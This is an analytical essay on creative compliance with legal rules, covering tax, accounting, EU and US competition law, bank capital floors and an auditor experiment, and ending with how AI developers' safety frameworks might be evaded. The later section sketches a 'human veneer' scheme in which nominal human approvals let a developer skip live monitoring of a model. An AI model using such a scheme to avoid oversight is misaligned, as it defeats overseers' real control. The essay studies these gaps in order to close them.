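Canada has had a general anti-avoidance rule since 1988. A court looks for a tax benefit, then for a transaction that the taxpayer made to obtain it, and finally for misuse or abuse of the tax law. A 2023 case shows how the last step can defeat literal compliance with a precise rule. Deans Knight, a Canadian company, had about C$90 million in unused losses and other deductions. It would have lost the right to use most of them if someone had taken control of it, which meant holding a majority of the votes. An investor used a contract to obtain much of the power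 and benefit of control without that majority. The arrangement resembled the orphan subsidiary, but the Supreme Court of Canada held that it abused the rule and refused the deductions.

Parliament strengthened the Canadian rule in 2024 in several ways:

- The rule now covers a transaction if a tax benefit was *one of* its main purposes. Previously a transaction was safe if its primary purpose was a genuine non-tax one.
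- A serious lack of economic substance now tends to indicate abuse.
- A taxpayer that loses can owe a penalty of 25% of the tax benefit, unless it disclosed the transaction.
- The tax authority has three more years to reassess a transaction that the taxpayer did not disclose.

Parliament also added a purpose clause to the rule. The clause requires the rule to balance taxpayers' need for certainty against the government's responsibility to protect the tax base. It also lets the rule apply whether or not anyone foresaw the strategy, so a taxpayer can't argue that Parliament knew about a gap and chose to leave it open.

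There is little measured evidence that general anti-avoidance rules reduce avoidance. Court victories are a poor measure, because a good rule would work mainly by deterring schemes, which then never reach court. Governments also tend to introduce these rules alongside new penalties and disclosure duties, which makes the effects hard to separate. Canada's changes to its rule are too recent for the courts to have tested them much.

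Experts disagree about how well general anti-avoidance rules work. Dodwell thought in 2015 that the British rule and modern methods of interpretation had made it "almost impossible" to gain an unintended advantage. The Canadian law professor David Duff, in *Responsive Regulation, Tax Compliance, and Tax Avoidance*, calls such rules "notoriously difficult to apply", particularly in countries with long and detailed tax codes. In the lease experiment, executives became more cautious under a vaguer accounting standard, which gives some reason to expect these rules to deter avoidance. But the experiment tested a principle that replaced a precise rule, whereas a general anti-avoidance rule operates alongside thousands of precise rules.

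### Britain's new accounting rules

McBarnet and her colleague Christopher Whelan studied a similar reform in British accounting. Company law already required accounts to give "a true and fair view", and directors had to depart from a specific rule if following it would prevent this. In 1991 a new body, the Financial Reporting Review Panel, began enforcing these duties. It could ask a court to make directors pay personally for correcting their accounts. The panel announced that technical compliance with a standard would not stop it from acting against accounts that were not true and fair.

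When McBarnet wrote in 2001, the panel had never used the override in this way. It had examined companies that used the override to *depart* from a specific rule, and had tended to make them follow the rule even when there was strong opinion that the resulting accounts were not true and fair. This could have suggested to other companies that the rules mattered more than the principle.

The Accounting Standards Board, which wrote the standards, was also working on one that required companies to report the substance of their transactions. That standard took nine years and four drafts because critics objected that the approach was too vague, uncertain and impractical. By 2001 the panel had used the finished standard once, against a small company.

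A power may go unused because it has deterred companies from doing what it forbids. McBarnet doubted that this had happened, because other observers still saw many accounts they considered "bullish". But she had no count of such accounts before and after the reform, so the panel may have deterred more than one can tell from its record.

There is better evidence that companies looked for ways around the new principles. One way was the "deadlocked joint venture", a 50-50 venture that neither partner claimed to control. If the venture owed £100 million, the debt would appear in neither partner's group accounts. The partners' claim was true if they really did share control, but investors still couldn't see the debt.

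Some companies argued that they could meet the true and fair requirement in the notes to the accounts, while the main figures followed the specific rules. Expert readers could find the truth in the notes. But banks and analysts use the main figures to calculate a company's debt ratio, which loan agreements often limit. The company would therefore keep most of the advantage of showing less debt in those figures.

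### How principles harden into rules

The Ramsay judges were explaining why this scheme failed, but they also unintentionally told planners that a scheme should last longer than a morning. Any court that gives reasons has to mention particular facts, and the next planner can change those facts, whichever side won.

Officials create similar material when they answer questions. Companies facing a broad duty reasonably want to know how it applies to them, and British tax officials often received informal requests about "no-names" transactions. The officials were reluctant to answer but found the requests useful for learning about new schemes. If an official accepts a scheme with a 30-day gap between two steps, the adviser can sell a scheme with the same gap to every client. Companies can even treat an official's failure to challenge a practice as approval.

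Lehman and Enron both designed transactions around numbers in accounting guidance. Lehman built Repo 105 to fall just outside an illustrative range, and Enron aimed for the exact minimum of outside equity.

Lobbying can also narrow a principle. After the Ramsay ruling, the British tax authority met lawyers' and accountants' professional bodies to negotiate how far it would apply the new approach. A 1999 review of Australian business taxation called for a clear statement that the general anti-avoidance rule would not affect straightforward uses of the tax law, but without "mapping the minefield" for avoiders. McBarnet replied that this only restated the problem, because honest companies and avoiders read the same guidance.

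John Braithwaite proposed keeping such guidance non-binding. But officials must then be willing to reject a scheme that copies an approved example, and to defend that decision in court.

### Why enforcers hold back

If an agency tests a broad power in court and loses, every other company learns how far it can go. As one British accounting regulator told McBarnet and Whelan, "A daft judge can kill a standard." Winning can also backfire, as it did in the Argyll case, which companies used to defend their orphan subsidiaries.

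The British tax authority therefore required its inspectors to get central clearance before relying on Ramsay. For about a decade, until 2022, its American counterpart required examiners to get a senior executive's approval before applying the economic substance penalty. These controls protect a new power from weak test cases, but they also mean officials rarely use it.

The accounting panel had other reasons for caution. A company might seek compensation if the panel accused it wrongly and its share price fell, or challenge the panel under human rights law. The panel's chairman called its powers "draconian". Some within the panel also worried about using a broad principle to override something Parliament had written into law.

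An enforcer can sensibly make little use of a broad principle for a while, because companies that don't know how far it reaches may stay well away from its limits. McBarnet compares such an enforcer with the Wizard of Oz, whose power depended on nobody looking behind the curtain. But if the enforcer never uses the principle, companies may decide that the enforcer doubts its own case.

### The rule-of-law objection

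The classic defence of tax planning comes from a British case of the 1930s. The Duke of Westminster signed deeds promising annual payments to his gardener and other staff, who kept working for him on the understanding that the payments would replace much of their wages. The Duke could deduct annual payments, but not wages, from the income on which he paid surtax. The House of Lords allowed the deduction and refused to treat the payments as wages merely because they were wages in substance. Lord Tomlin said that "Every man is entitled if he can to order his affairs" so as to owe less tax.

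This decision rests on the principle that people should be able to find out what tax they owe before they act, and that only Parliament should decide it. A general anti-avoidance rule gives officials and judges more discretion, which they use after the taxpayer has acted. Critics of the Ramsay approach complained of retrospective law and arbitrary power. McBarnet and Whelan call the enforcers' position "creative control" because a broad power can make an official look as inventive as the avoider.

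Lord Hoffmann, a former Law Lord whom Dodwell quotes, doubted that a law has a spirit separate from its words. He argued that Parliament can intend to impose a tax only by passing a statute. If the statute, properly interpreted, doesn't impose the tax, Parliament didn't intend to impose it, and an official who claims otherwise is making up a law.

Dodwell adds that officials don't always accept arguments about the spirit of the law that would help the taxpayer. In the Lobler case, a man mistakenly chose the wrong way to cash in an insurance bond. He faced a huge tax charge in one year and a loss he couldn't use in the next. The British tax authority insisted that it had to collect the tax due under the law. A tribunal eventually gave him relief by correcting his mistake, not by appealing to the spirit of the law.

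Hoffmann's argument is strong against officials who invent a purpose. It is weaker against Ramsay, because the proper interpretation he had in mind includes reading a statute for its purpose. It also doesn't count against a general anti-avoidance rule as such, because the rule is itself a statute, in which Parliament states that it does not want people to keep certain benefits that other provisions would give them.

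The complaint about uncertainty is harder to answer. Duff thinks adding clear principles to the detailed rules would help judges apply the general rule more consistently. He also argues that people lose trust in a tax system that others can abuse, and then become less willing to pay. McBarnet accepts that uncertainty is a real problem, but points out that governments turned to these powers because people were abusing the precise rules.

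How much uncertainty matters also depends on who faces it. An employee with an ordinary salary has little to fear from the British rule, whereas a company that buys a circular series of loans has chosen to operate where the law is least clear. The double reasonableness test gives even that company the benefit of the doubt. This is a fair compromise, although some schemes will survive because a reasonable person could defend them.

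### Article 13 of the Digital Markets Act

The EU's Digital Markets Act regulates "gatekeepers", large technology companies whose platforms other businesses depend on to reach customers. Article 13 bans circumvention directly, unlike a general statement of purpose. It forbids companies from splitting up a service to stay below the size thresholds for regulation, and gatekeepers from undermining their specific duties through contracts, technology, interface design or any other behaviour.

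A company can still drop below a threshold by changing what it does. Meta removed business users from its Marketplace service, which had fewer than 10,000 active business users in 2024. The European Commission then took the service off its list, according to its *Annual report on the implementation of Regulation (EU) 2022/1925* (2026). If the businesses really left, Meta had changed the substance of the service as well as its form.

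Apple's response to the Act has been more contentious. In January 2024 it announced that it would allow rival app stores in the EU, but introduced a fee of €0.50 for each first annual installation of an app above one million. A free app with three million such installations could therefore cost its developer €1 million a year even if it earned nothing. According to Xinhua's *Apple makes further concessions as EU's Digital Markets Act gains traction* (2026), each change Apple made for the regulators came with new terms that helped it keep its market position.

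Article 5(4) of the Act requires gatekeepers to let developers direct customers to offers elsewhere, free of charge with a few exceptions. In April 2025 the European Commission fined Apple €500 million for restricting this. The Commission relied on this specific duty. The title page of its decision, *Case DMA.100109* (2025), cites Article 5(4) and the provisions on non-compliance and penalties, but not Article 13. The Commission fined Meta €200 million the same day, also under a specific duty, for making users choose between paying and agreeing to personalised advertising.

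Apple then collected fees on these outside purchases under new names. According to Wolters Kluwer's *Progress at the Expense of Accountability*, Apple charged an "initial acquisition fee" of 2% and a "store services fee" of 5% to 13%. The Coalition for App Fairness, which campaigns against Apple's terms, counted a third charge in its *DMA Health Check* and put the total at up to 20%.

On August 18, 2026, Apple (2026) announced another set of terms, which it said would "resolve" its disagreements with the Commission. From October, it would drop the acquisition and store services fees and charge 15% when an app from its store sends a customer elsewhere to buy something. For apps from outside its store, a 5% commission would replace the installation fee.

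A Commission spokesperson welcomed the changes and said the Commission would monitor how Apple carried them out. Wolters Kluwer argues that the new charge still doesn't comply with Article 5(4), and objects that the Commission negotiated in private without publishing a reasoned decision. Competitors therefore have no decision to challenge in court and can't tell how the Commission now reads the Act. Settling may have opened the market sooner than several more years of litigation would have. But if the 15% fee defeats the Act's purpose, the anti-circumvention clause has not prevented that, and the Commission's public approval will make the fee harder to challenge.

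The European Commission heard similar worries when it reviewed the Act. Its *Commission Staff Working Document* (2026) reports that some respondents complained of "formalistic compliance tactics" and many wanted stronger enforcement.

### Epic v. Apple

An American court went further than the Commission and held Apple in contempt for defeating the purpose of an order. Epic Games, the maker of *Fortnite*, had sued Apple in 2020 over its App Store rules. In 2021 a judge ordered Apple to stop "prohibiting" developers from including buttons, links or "other calls to action" that direct customers to other ways to pay. The order did not mention commissions.

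Apple considered two plans in response, according to the appeals court opinion attached to its Supreme Court petition (Apple, 2026). It could charge no commission on outside purchases but tightly restrict the links, or it could relax most of the restrictions and charge 27%. Apple combined the 27% commission with the tight restrictions.

Apple's usual commission was 30%, so a developer saved three percentage points by using a link. But the developer then had to pay another company to process the payment, which Apple knew would cost more than 3%. If it cost 4%, the developer would keep $6.90 of a $10 sale made through the link, compared with $7.00 through Apple's system, before counting customers who gave up before paying. The court found no evidence that any developer had chosen the link on these terms.

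Apple also showed a warning before each link opened. Its staff chose the words "external website" because they sounded "scary". Developers could use a "plain button", but its background had to match the page, so it did not look like a button.

In April 2025 the trial judge held Apple in contempt and banned all commissions on outside purchases. That December the appeals court upheld the contempt finding. Two of the restrictions plainly breached the order, which required Apple to allow buttons and other calls to action. The court assumed that the other restrictions, including the warning, complied with the order's wording, but held that they violated its "spirit". It also found that a commission high enough to make links pointless effectively prohibited them. If Apple could avoid contempt because the order had not named its plan, the judge would have to write a new order for each new plan.

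The appeals court held that the trial judge went too far in banning every commission, because the original order ruled out only a prohibitive one. It also accepted that a company should not be in contempt if it follows a reasonable reading of an order in good faith. Apple could not use that defence, because the court considered its reading unreasonable and its own documents showed bad faith. The judge needed nine days of hearings and many internal documents to establish this. A tax official reviewing an ordinary return would rarely have either.

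Apple's objection resembles the rule-of-law case against anti-avoidance rules. Apple told the Supreme Court that a company should be in contempt only if a court order clearly forbade the precise conduct, and that several other appeals courts apply this standard. In one of its examples, a judge blocked a government ban on offshore drilling, and officials issued a new ban that the judge considered the same in substance. An appeals court held that they were not in contempt, because the judge's order had not forbidden a new ban. A commentary from AEI, an American think tank, also stresses fair notice, since contempt can bring severe penalties. Apple adds that one judge may identify the contempt, prosecute it and set the punishment.

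On the other hand, the judge who wrote the order knows its purpose far better than a court can know what a parliament intended decades earlier. Apple's lawyers could also have asked the judge whether a 27% commission was acceptable before Apple imposed it.

The Supreme Court agreed on June 30, 2026 to decide whether a court may base contempt on an order's spirit when the order does not address the conduct. The public record of the case, *Apple Inc., Petitioner v. Epic Games, Inc* (U.S. Supreme Court, 2026), lists the argument for January 11, 2027. Justice Elena Kagan refused in August to pause the lower-court proceedings. According to Apple's court filing that month (2026), the trial judge had to work out a commission based on the costs "genuinely and reasonably necessary" for coordinating the links. This would add a specific figure to what had been a broad ban on prohibiting links.

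## Do disclosure duties, fixed floors and outside decision-makers stop it?

The contempt case against Apple depended on a long inquiry into the purpose of a court order and the company's motives. Lawmakers can avoid that kind of inquiry by making firms report their schemes, setting a minimum that a firm's own calculations can't reduce, or having outsiders write the rules and judge whether firms have met them.

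### Reporting tax schemes early

Since 2004, the firms that design and sell tax schemes in Britain, known as promoters, have had to report new schemes to the tax authority, HM Revenue and Customs (HMRC). HMRC gives each reported scheme a reference number, which clients must put on their tax returns. The duty can apply even to lawful schemes, so HMRC doesn't have to show that a scheme is abusive. According to HMRC's *Tax avoidance disclosure statistics explanatory guidance*, clients must report a scheme themselves if they devised it, if the promoter is abroad, or if lawyers' confidentiality rules stop the promoter from giving the details.

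The main benefit of early disclosure is that it gives the government time to change the law before many people use a scheme. Suppose 1,000 people could each save £20,000 with a tax scheme. If HMRC learns of it only from their tax returns, the government could lose £20 million. If HMRC learns of it at the launch and Parliament changes the law after 50 people have used it, the government loses £1 million.

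HMRC used the reports in this way. Official figures in Tax Journal's *Anti-avoidance legislation figures* show the government changed the law to deal with 572 disclosed schemes between June 2005 and May 2011. The number fell from 223 in the first of those years to 17 in the last. One change can block several schemes. *Tax avoidance*, a report by the National Audit Office, the public spending watchdog, reports 93 changes to tax law since the duty began.

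The number of schemes promoters reported also fell, from 587 in 2004/05 to 77 in the year to September 2013, according to Pinsent Masons' *Tax avoidance scheme disclosures at record low* (2013). Promoters may have invented fewer schemes or stopped reporting some of them. The National Audit Office found that promoters had disclosed over 100 new schemes in each of the previous four years. It saw no evidence that people were using avoidance schemes less, even though HMRC believed most would fail in court.

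Schemes for "disguised remuneration" suggest that promoters may stop disclosing schemes when disclosure exposes users to earlier tax demands. In a typical scheme, an employer pays staff through loans that nobody expects them to repay, because a loan isn't taxable as pay. Promoters disclosed 113 such schemes between 2004 and 2014, according to HMRC's *Disclosure of Disguised Remuneration schemes*. A 2014 law then let HMRC demand disputed tax before a court had ruled, and schemes that fell under the disclosure duty were among those covered. Nobody disclosed a new scheme of this kind over the next five years, and HMRC believes the law was the reason.

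A promoter that ignores the duty clearly breaches it, but HMRC has to find the scheme by other means before it can act, which the duty was supposed to make unnecessary. By September 2022 HMRC had won tribunal cases over 14 schemes that promoters had failed to report, according to Ross Martin's *Use of marketed tax avoidance schemes in the UK 2020-21*. It had also used a newer power to give reference numbers to 19 schemes that it reasonably suspected promoters should have disclosed. This makes silence less useful to a promoter.

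### Listing uncertain tax positions

The American tax authority, the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), tried to get similar information from the companies themselves. Since 2007, accounting rules have required American companies to show reserves for uncertain tax positions in their public accounts, meaning amounts set aside for tax they may have to pay if the authorities reject their reading of the law. But companies combine their reserves for different countries into one total, so the IRS could not tell which American claims they were worried about.

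In 2010 the IRS introduced Schedule UTP, a form on which large companies must list and describe each federal tax position for which they have recorded a reserve. They must also list positions they expect to defend in court, even without a reserve. The head of the IRS said one aim was to stop companies from "pushing the envelope too far".

The form relies on a decision the company makes in its own accounts. Suppose a company claims a doubtful deduction that saves it $10 million in tax. If it sets aside $4 million in case the IRS rejects the deduction, it has to list the deduction on the form. But if it can persuade its auditor that no reserve is necessary, it can usually leave the deduction off. It still claims the full $10 million tax saving, and its reported profit is $4 million higher.

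Towery (2017), in *Unintended Consequences of Linking Tax Return Disclosures to Financial Reporting*, tested whether companies did this. The IRS gave her access to confidential tax returns, which she compared with the same companies' public accounts for 2007 to 2011. Companies with at least $100 million in assets had to file the form from 2010, but smaller ones did not have to until at least 2012, so she could also compare the two groups.

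Companies reported lower reserves once they had to file, but they did not claim fewer tax benefits. Towery concluded that they had changed their accounts to avoid listing positions. Reserves fell more at companies that the IRS audited continually, which had the most reason to expect questions about anything they listed. *Does Schedule UTP Have Uniform Long-Run Effects on Corporate Tax Planning?*, which covers 2008 to 2013, also found that companies reported smaller uncertain benefits while the tax rate they paid did not change.

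*Reactions to Schedule UTP*, an article in Strategic Finance, reports that about half of the companies that filed the form listed only one position, and the rest listed an average of two. It calls these low numbers surprising because earlier research had put companies' reserves at 1% to 2% of their total assets, or $100 million to $200 million for a company with $10 billion in assets.

The reserves may have fallen for a more innocent reason. Wu (2022) found that companies had been setting aside too much before the form existed, and that their reserves became more accurate afterwards. Companies under continual audit might also have had the most reason to correct their figures, so the larger fall in their reserves doesn't rule this out. Under either explanation, the form changed what companies reported in their accounts more than how they planned their taxes.

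### A minimum that a bank's own models can't reduce

Disclosure duties still let a firm judge itself generously, but a fixed floor limits how much it can gain by doing so. The best-known example comes from banking, where researchers had found that banks' own models underestimated risk when a lower estimate saved them capital. In 2017 the international committee of bank supervisors agreed on reforms, including a floor, that it hoped would "restore credibility" to the calculations (Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, *Basel III*, 2017).

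One of the reforms, the "output floor", requires a bank to calculate its total risk-weighted assets twice, once with its own models where it has permission to use them and once with regulators' standard weights. The total it uses for its capital requirement can't be lower than 72.5% of the standard total.

Suppose a bank's only loan is €100 million, with a standard weight of 100%. A 60% weight from its own model would cut the capital it needs from €8 million to €4.8 million, but the floor raises that to €100 million × 72.5% × 8% = €5.8 million. The bank still saves €2.2 million by using its own model, but lowering its estimate further wouldn't save more.

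The floor applies to the bank's total, not to each loan, so a high estimate on one loan can offset a low estimate on another. Suppose the bank has two loans of €100 million, both with a standard weight of 100%. Their combined floor is €145 million. If the bank's models give weights of 50% and 100%, the total is €150 million. That is above the floor, so the floor has no effect, even if the 50% is unrealistic.

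A floor also makes the requirement less sensitive to real differences in risk. Once a bank is at the floor, replacing a risky loan with a safer one of the same standard weight doesn't reduce the capital it needs. The bank could also replace safe loans with riskier, more profitable ones of the same weight without needing more capital. Regulators therefore still have to choose the standard weights well, and banks can still study a precise rule for ways around it.

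The available figures are mostly projections. By 2028 the floor should raise the requirement for 24% of banks worldwide, up from 6% at the end of 2021 (*Basel III output floor set to bind 24% of banks*). Another estimate from the Basel Committee's data is that the whole reform package would raise minimum capital requirements for 84 large international banks by 2.1% (*Basel III reforms expected to lift large bank capital requirements by 2.1%*). These figures measure how much capital the rules would require, not whether banks will make more honest estimates or find ways to adapt.

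### The floor in the EU, Britain and the United States

The main threat to the floor so far is that governments may weaken it or never adopt it. Adoption varies a good deal:

| | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| EU | In force but not yet at full strength; officials are considering permanent relief |
| UK | Final rules published; they start on January 1, 2027, and the floor reaches full strength in 2030 |
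| US | Regulators have proposed new rules without the floor and expect a final vote this month |

In the EU, the full output floor would increase banks' risk-weighted assets by an average of 8% by 2033, or about €500 billion in total (Walker (2025), in *EU banks face €500bn RWAs surge from full output floor*). Temporary reliefs reduce its effect until then. France's banking regulator wants permanent changes, while supervisors in Finland and the Netherlands are resisting the push for relief (Wilkes (2026), in *French regulator wants permanent changes to EU’s output floor*). Walker (2026), in *Rewriting the output floor*, found that making the temporary reliefs permanent would reduce requirements by 2033 more than the other options under discussion would.

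Britain delayed its version by a year but kept the floor. A&O Shearman's *UK PRA final policy on implementation of Basel 3.1 standards* (2026) gives the start date as January 1, 2027. New rules on banks' own models for trading risk follow a year later.

The largest American banks currently calculate their capital requirements in two ways and must meet the stricter result. In March 2026 the OCC and other regulators proposed replacing this with a single calculation, according to the OCC's bulletin *Regulatory Capital* (2026). Schroeder (2026) reported in *Bowman* on December 1 that Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's head of supervision, expected the central bank to approve the final rules by the end of the year.

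For ordinary lending, the proposal is stricter than the floor because banks could no longer use their own models at all. This would remove the kind of estimate that German banks had skewed in their own favour. Bowman (2026), in *Statements on Bank Capital Proposals*, called the change the most significant departure from the international agreement and said it would mean higher requirements for American banks than for their foreign competitors.

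The proposal does the reverse for trading. Banks could still use their own models, and the standard figure would be a ceiling. If the standard method required $80 million and the bank's model required $50 million, the bank would need $50 million. If the model required $100 million, the bank would need only $80 million. Michael Barr, a Federal Reserve governor, voted against the proposal and warned in *Statement on Bank Capital Proposals by Governor Michael S. Barr* (2026) that rejecting the floor would encourage other countries to do the same. Two months later, Wilkes (2026) reported in *Europe's next chore* that the American decision had left the EU with difficult choices.

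### Letting someone else write the rules

A firm can't leave a loophole in a rule that someone else writes. In the United States, experts at the Financial Accounting Standards Board, a private non-profit body, write the accounting standards for listed companies. These experts don't work for the companies that follow the standards. The SEC, the federal market regulator, oversees the board and enforces the standards.

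Independent rule-writers did not stop creative compliance in accounting. Lehman designed Repo 105 around the American accounting board's guidance on collateral, and the companies that filed Schedule UTP seem to have used the discretion in the board's standard on tax reserves. Critics can also delay a standard, as they did with Britain's rule on reporting the substance of transactions. But an independent rule-writer can repair a rule without the consent of the firm that exploited it, as the American board did in 2011 when it removed the collateral test that Lehman had relied on.

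Companies also usually choose and pay the auditors who judge whether they have followed the rules. An auditor that is too strict may lose the client. Enron's auditor also earned millions of dollars advising on the deals it had to check. After Enron collapsed, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 created a body to oversee the auditors of public companies, with powers to investigate and fine them. The act also restricted the other services that auditors could sell to the same client. Three former heads of the SEC wanted to require companies to change auditors regularly, but Congress did not adopt this, and companies still pay the firms that audit them.

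### The Gujarat experiment

*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) tested what happens when the client no longer chooses or pays the auditor. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories with high pollution potential had to hire an auditor to measure their emissions three times a year and report to the state regulator. As safeguards, auditors already needed official certification, could lose it for false reports, and could not audit the same factory for more than three years in a row.

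The system worked badly anyway. Factories paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480 at the time) for an audit, but a proper audit of a typical textile factory cost about 40,000 rupees, so many auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements.

The researchers worked with the regulator and randomly assigned about half of 473 factories to a new system, which changed several things at once:

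- The researchers chose each factory's auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work.
- Independent engineers repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings without warning.
- In the second year, more accurate auditors earned more, from 35,000 to 52,500 rupees per audit.

The engineers also rechecked some factories under the old system. For particles in boiler smoke, the auditors there had reported that 93% of factories were within the legal limit, but 59% of the engineers' readings were above it. The auditors' readings were also suspiciously close to the limit. The table shows the share that fell between 75% and 100% of it:

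| | Auditors' readings | Engineers' readings |
|---|---|---|
| Factory chose and paid the auditor | 73% | 19% |
| New system | 39% | 14% |

The engineers' readings showed that actual emissions were much more spread out, so the cluster did not arise mainly from factories cleaning up just enough to comply. Auditors probably found a number just below the limit convenient because it attracted less attention than an unusually good result.

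Across all pollutants, auditors under the old system falsely reported that a reading was within the limit in 29% of cases. The new system reduced such false reports by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time and reported more pollution where they had an assigned client and a fixed fee, so the improvement did not depend on finding more honest auditors.

Average factory pollution also fell by 0.21 standard deviations, mostly at the dirtiest factories, which faced the regulator's harshest penalties. The share of readings within the limit hardly changed. The estimated fall in pollution shrinks to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations when the analysis limits the influence of a few extreme readings.

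Duflo and colleagues could not separate the effects of the four changes, because they introduced most of them together. Reported pollution jumped when accuracy pay began in the second year, which suggests that the pay had an effect of its own. The researchers warned that the results might not apply to other industries or countries. The experiment lasted only two years, so factories and auditors had little time to develop private arrangements under the new system. Factories still knew when the auditor was coming and could run their pollution controls harder that day.

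False readings break the rules outright, unlike creative compliance, but the experiment is still relevant because firms can shop for a favourable judgement in either case. Lehman did this when it turned to a London law firm. An adviser assigned by someone else would have had less reason to give Lehman the answer it wanted. But an independent judge must also be asked the right question, since a more independent auditor with the same narrow task as Lehman's could still have approved Repo 105.

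### Ranking the evidence

The evidence is strongest for independent judges, because the Gujarat study assigned factories at random and measured both the honesty of the reports and the pollution itself. That evidence concerns how auditors are chosen and paid. The case for independent rule-writers rests on examples, several of which are failures.

Official figures show that early disclosures helped the British government change the law, but not how much avoidance this prevented. The American studies compare large numbers of companies before and after a new duty, and show the limits of disclosure more clearly than its benefits. A duty to report works poorly when a firm can escape it by changing its own judgement.

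The output floor has the weakest evidence, although its mechanism is the simplest. The research on German banks is good evidence of the problem the floor addresses, but not of how well the floor works. Measuring that will require data on whether banks' estimates and lending change once the floor applies in full, which in the EU will not be before 2033.

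## Which of these devices would work on AI developers' frameworks?

A tax authority that challenges a scheme usually has four advantages: Parliament has decided what the tax is for, the authority can demand documents, a judge independent of the taxpayer decides the case, and a taxpayer who loses has to pay. Remedies for creative compliance rely on some mix of these advantages, and AI developers' frameworks provide each one only in part.

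### Purpose, facts, a judge and a penalty

An anti-avoidance rule needs a purpose that the firm can't redefine. When OpenAI explained in February 2026 why GPT-5.3-Codex did not need misalignment safeguards, it appealed to its own "intended meaning". A taxpayer can't do this because Parliament writes tax law, but an AI developer writes the framework it is supposed to follow. The purpose therefore has to come from a law or an outside code, or the developer has to write it down before a dispute begins.

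Outsiders also need the facts. Valukas could reconstruct Lehman's motives because he had its internal documents. In AI disputes, the important facts are often test results and staff opinions. OpenAI told Nolan that internal experts had confirmed GPT-5.3-Codex's lack of long-range autonomy, but the public can't examine their reasoning. California's Office of Emergency Services receives regular summaries of the risks from models that companies use internally, but these are confidential and exempt from the state's public records law, according to AGORA's copy of SB 53. The EU's AI Office, which oversees the largest models, gets each signatory's unredacted framework. But *Regulating General Purpose AI in the EU* (Torchio and Goodger, 2025) points out that companies have to send the office a full report on a model only when they release it.

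OpenAI's leadership decides whether to release a model. According to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, the internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and recommends whether the model is safe enough to deploy. Gallagher notes that no independent body exists to settle a dispute about a framework before the model ships. California's Attorney General can sue afterwards. The European Commission also has enforcement powers, but the experts who led the drafting of the Code's safety chapter said the AI Office's safety unit needed to grow to 100 people, in a statement that appears with the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*.

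The penalties are small in the United States. The maximum under SB 53 is $1 million. Anthropic's revenue was reportedly approaching $20 billion a year in early 2026, according to Gallagher, and at that rate the company would take in $1 million about every 26 minutes. Fines under the EU's AI Act can be much larger. Yew and colleagues give the maximum as €35 million or 7% of global revenue, although the limit for general-purpose models is lower.

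### Purpose clauses in the EU Code and the state laws

Under a recital in the safety chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), signatories agree to interpret every commitment in light of the aim of assessing and mitigating systemic risks. They also recognise that this "purposive interpretation" is particularly important because AI develops so quickly. If they are unsure how to apply the appendix on identifying risks, they should resolve the doubt in good faith, considering the likelihood and severity of harm.

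The Code shares the AI Act's mixed aims of promoting innovation and protecting people, but under its recital, readers should interpret the commitments by reference to risk. This helps because it gives them a single purpose to apply.

The Code also states that following it is not "conclusive evidence" of compliance with the Act. This is close to John Braithwaite's proposal to make the broad duty binding and treat the detailed rules as guidance. A company that satisfied the wording of the Code but left a serious risk unaddressed could still be found in breach of the Act.

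The interpretation recital has limits, though. Companies can also argue from purpose. In another recital, signatories recognise that a provider may achieve equal or better safety by more efficient alternative means. This is sensible, but a company could also use it to defend skipping a measure it disliked. The interpretation recital also covers only the Code's wording, not that of each company's framework. If a developer read its own threshold too narrowly, the Commission would have to argue that the developer had broken the Code's separate duty to implement the framework.

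SB 53 has a shorter instruction to construe the act liberally "to effectuate its purposes". A court could use this to hold that a company relying on a strained reading has failed to "comply with" its framework. But the purposes in the act's findings mostly concern transparency, and a company that openly publishes a weak framework is transparent. A prosecutor would get more help from the finding that safety depends partly on developers taking due care in proportion to foreseeable risks.

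New York's RAISE Act contains almost the same finding but no instruction on how to interpret the law (New York State Senate, *An Act to amend the general business law*, 2026). However, it creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services that can make rules. The office may add reporting and publication duties consistent with the act's "underlying purpose". The office could probably use this power to make companies publish how they interpret their frameworks, but not to decide what the frameworks require.

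Developers also state aims in their frameworks, such as OpenAI's aim of building confidence that it is meeting its commitments. A stated aim can help readers interpret a framework, but it is weaker than a rule requiring the company to accept the interpretation that serves that aim. In the reported exchanges over GPT-5.3-Codex, neither OpenAI nor its critics cited such a rule, which suggests that the Preparedness Framework has none.

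### A model clause and a way around it

A law could require every framework to include a purpose clause like this one:

> This framework is meant to keep the risk of catastrophic harm from the company's models low, whether the company releases them or only uses them itself. A duty still applies if its wording is unclear, or if changing the name, form or timing of a model, test or release would let the company escape the duty without reducing the risk.

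The opening sentence fixes the purpose before the company wants to release a particular model. The other sentence targets moves such as Google describing a public model as "experimental".

Yew and colleagues expect some firms to try to escape AI rules with a "human veneer", a person who nominally stands between the software and its effects. Suppose a framework requires live monitoring of any model that works for more than an hour without human approval. A developer runs 60 copies of a model and has one employee click "continue" for each copy every 50 minutes. No copy works for more than an hour without approval, so the developer has followed the framework's wording. But the employee has to approve a request every 50 seconds and can't check much of the work.

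Under the model clause, the employee's clicks alone would not be enough. The developer would have to show that the approvals reduced the risk. The approvals might meet that test if the employee regularly caught and stopped dangerous actions. If the employee had approved every one of 10,000 requests, including several that were obviously dangerous, the developer would have to monitor the model.

The purpose clause works here because it shifts the argument from wording to evidence. But the developer holds that evidence in its approval logs, and if it also decides what the logs show, it can conclude that its employee was attentive. A purpose clause therefore achieves little unless someone else can see the logs and overrule the developer.

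The clause also would not help if a company had openly set its threshold too high, because the wording would be clear and the company would not have changed the form of anything. If a company had adopted the clause voluntarily, SB 53 would let the company later remove it.

### The British test applied to GPT-5.3-Codex

The UK's general anti-avoidance rule is more cautious. Under its double reasonableness test, an official must reasonably conclude that a tax advantage was a main purpose of an arrangement, and then show that nobody could reasonably defend the arrangement. The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex is a useful test case because both sides have a serious argument.

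Here the arrangement is OpenAI's decision to release the model and use it internally without the misalignment safeguards that its framework lists for High cyber ability. The advantage is that OpenAI did not have to finish those safeguards or delay the model.

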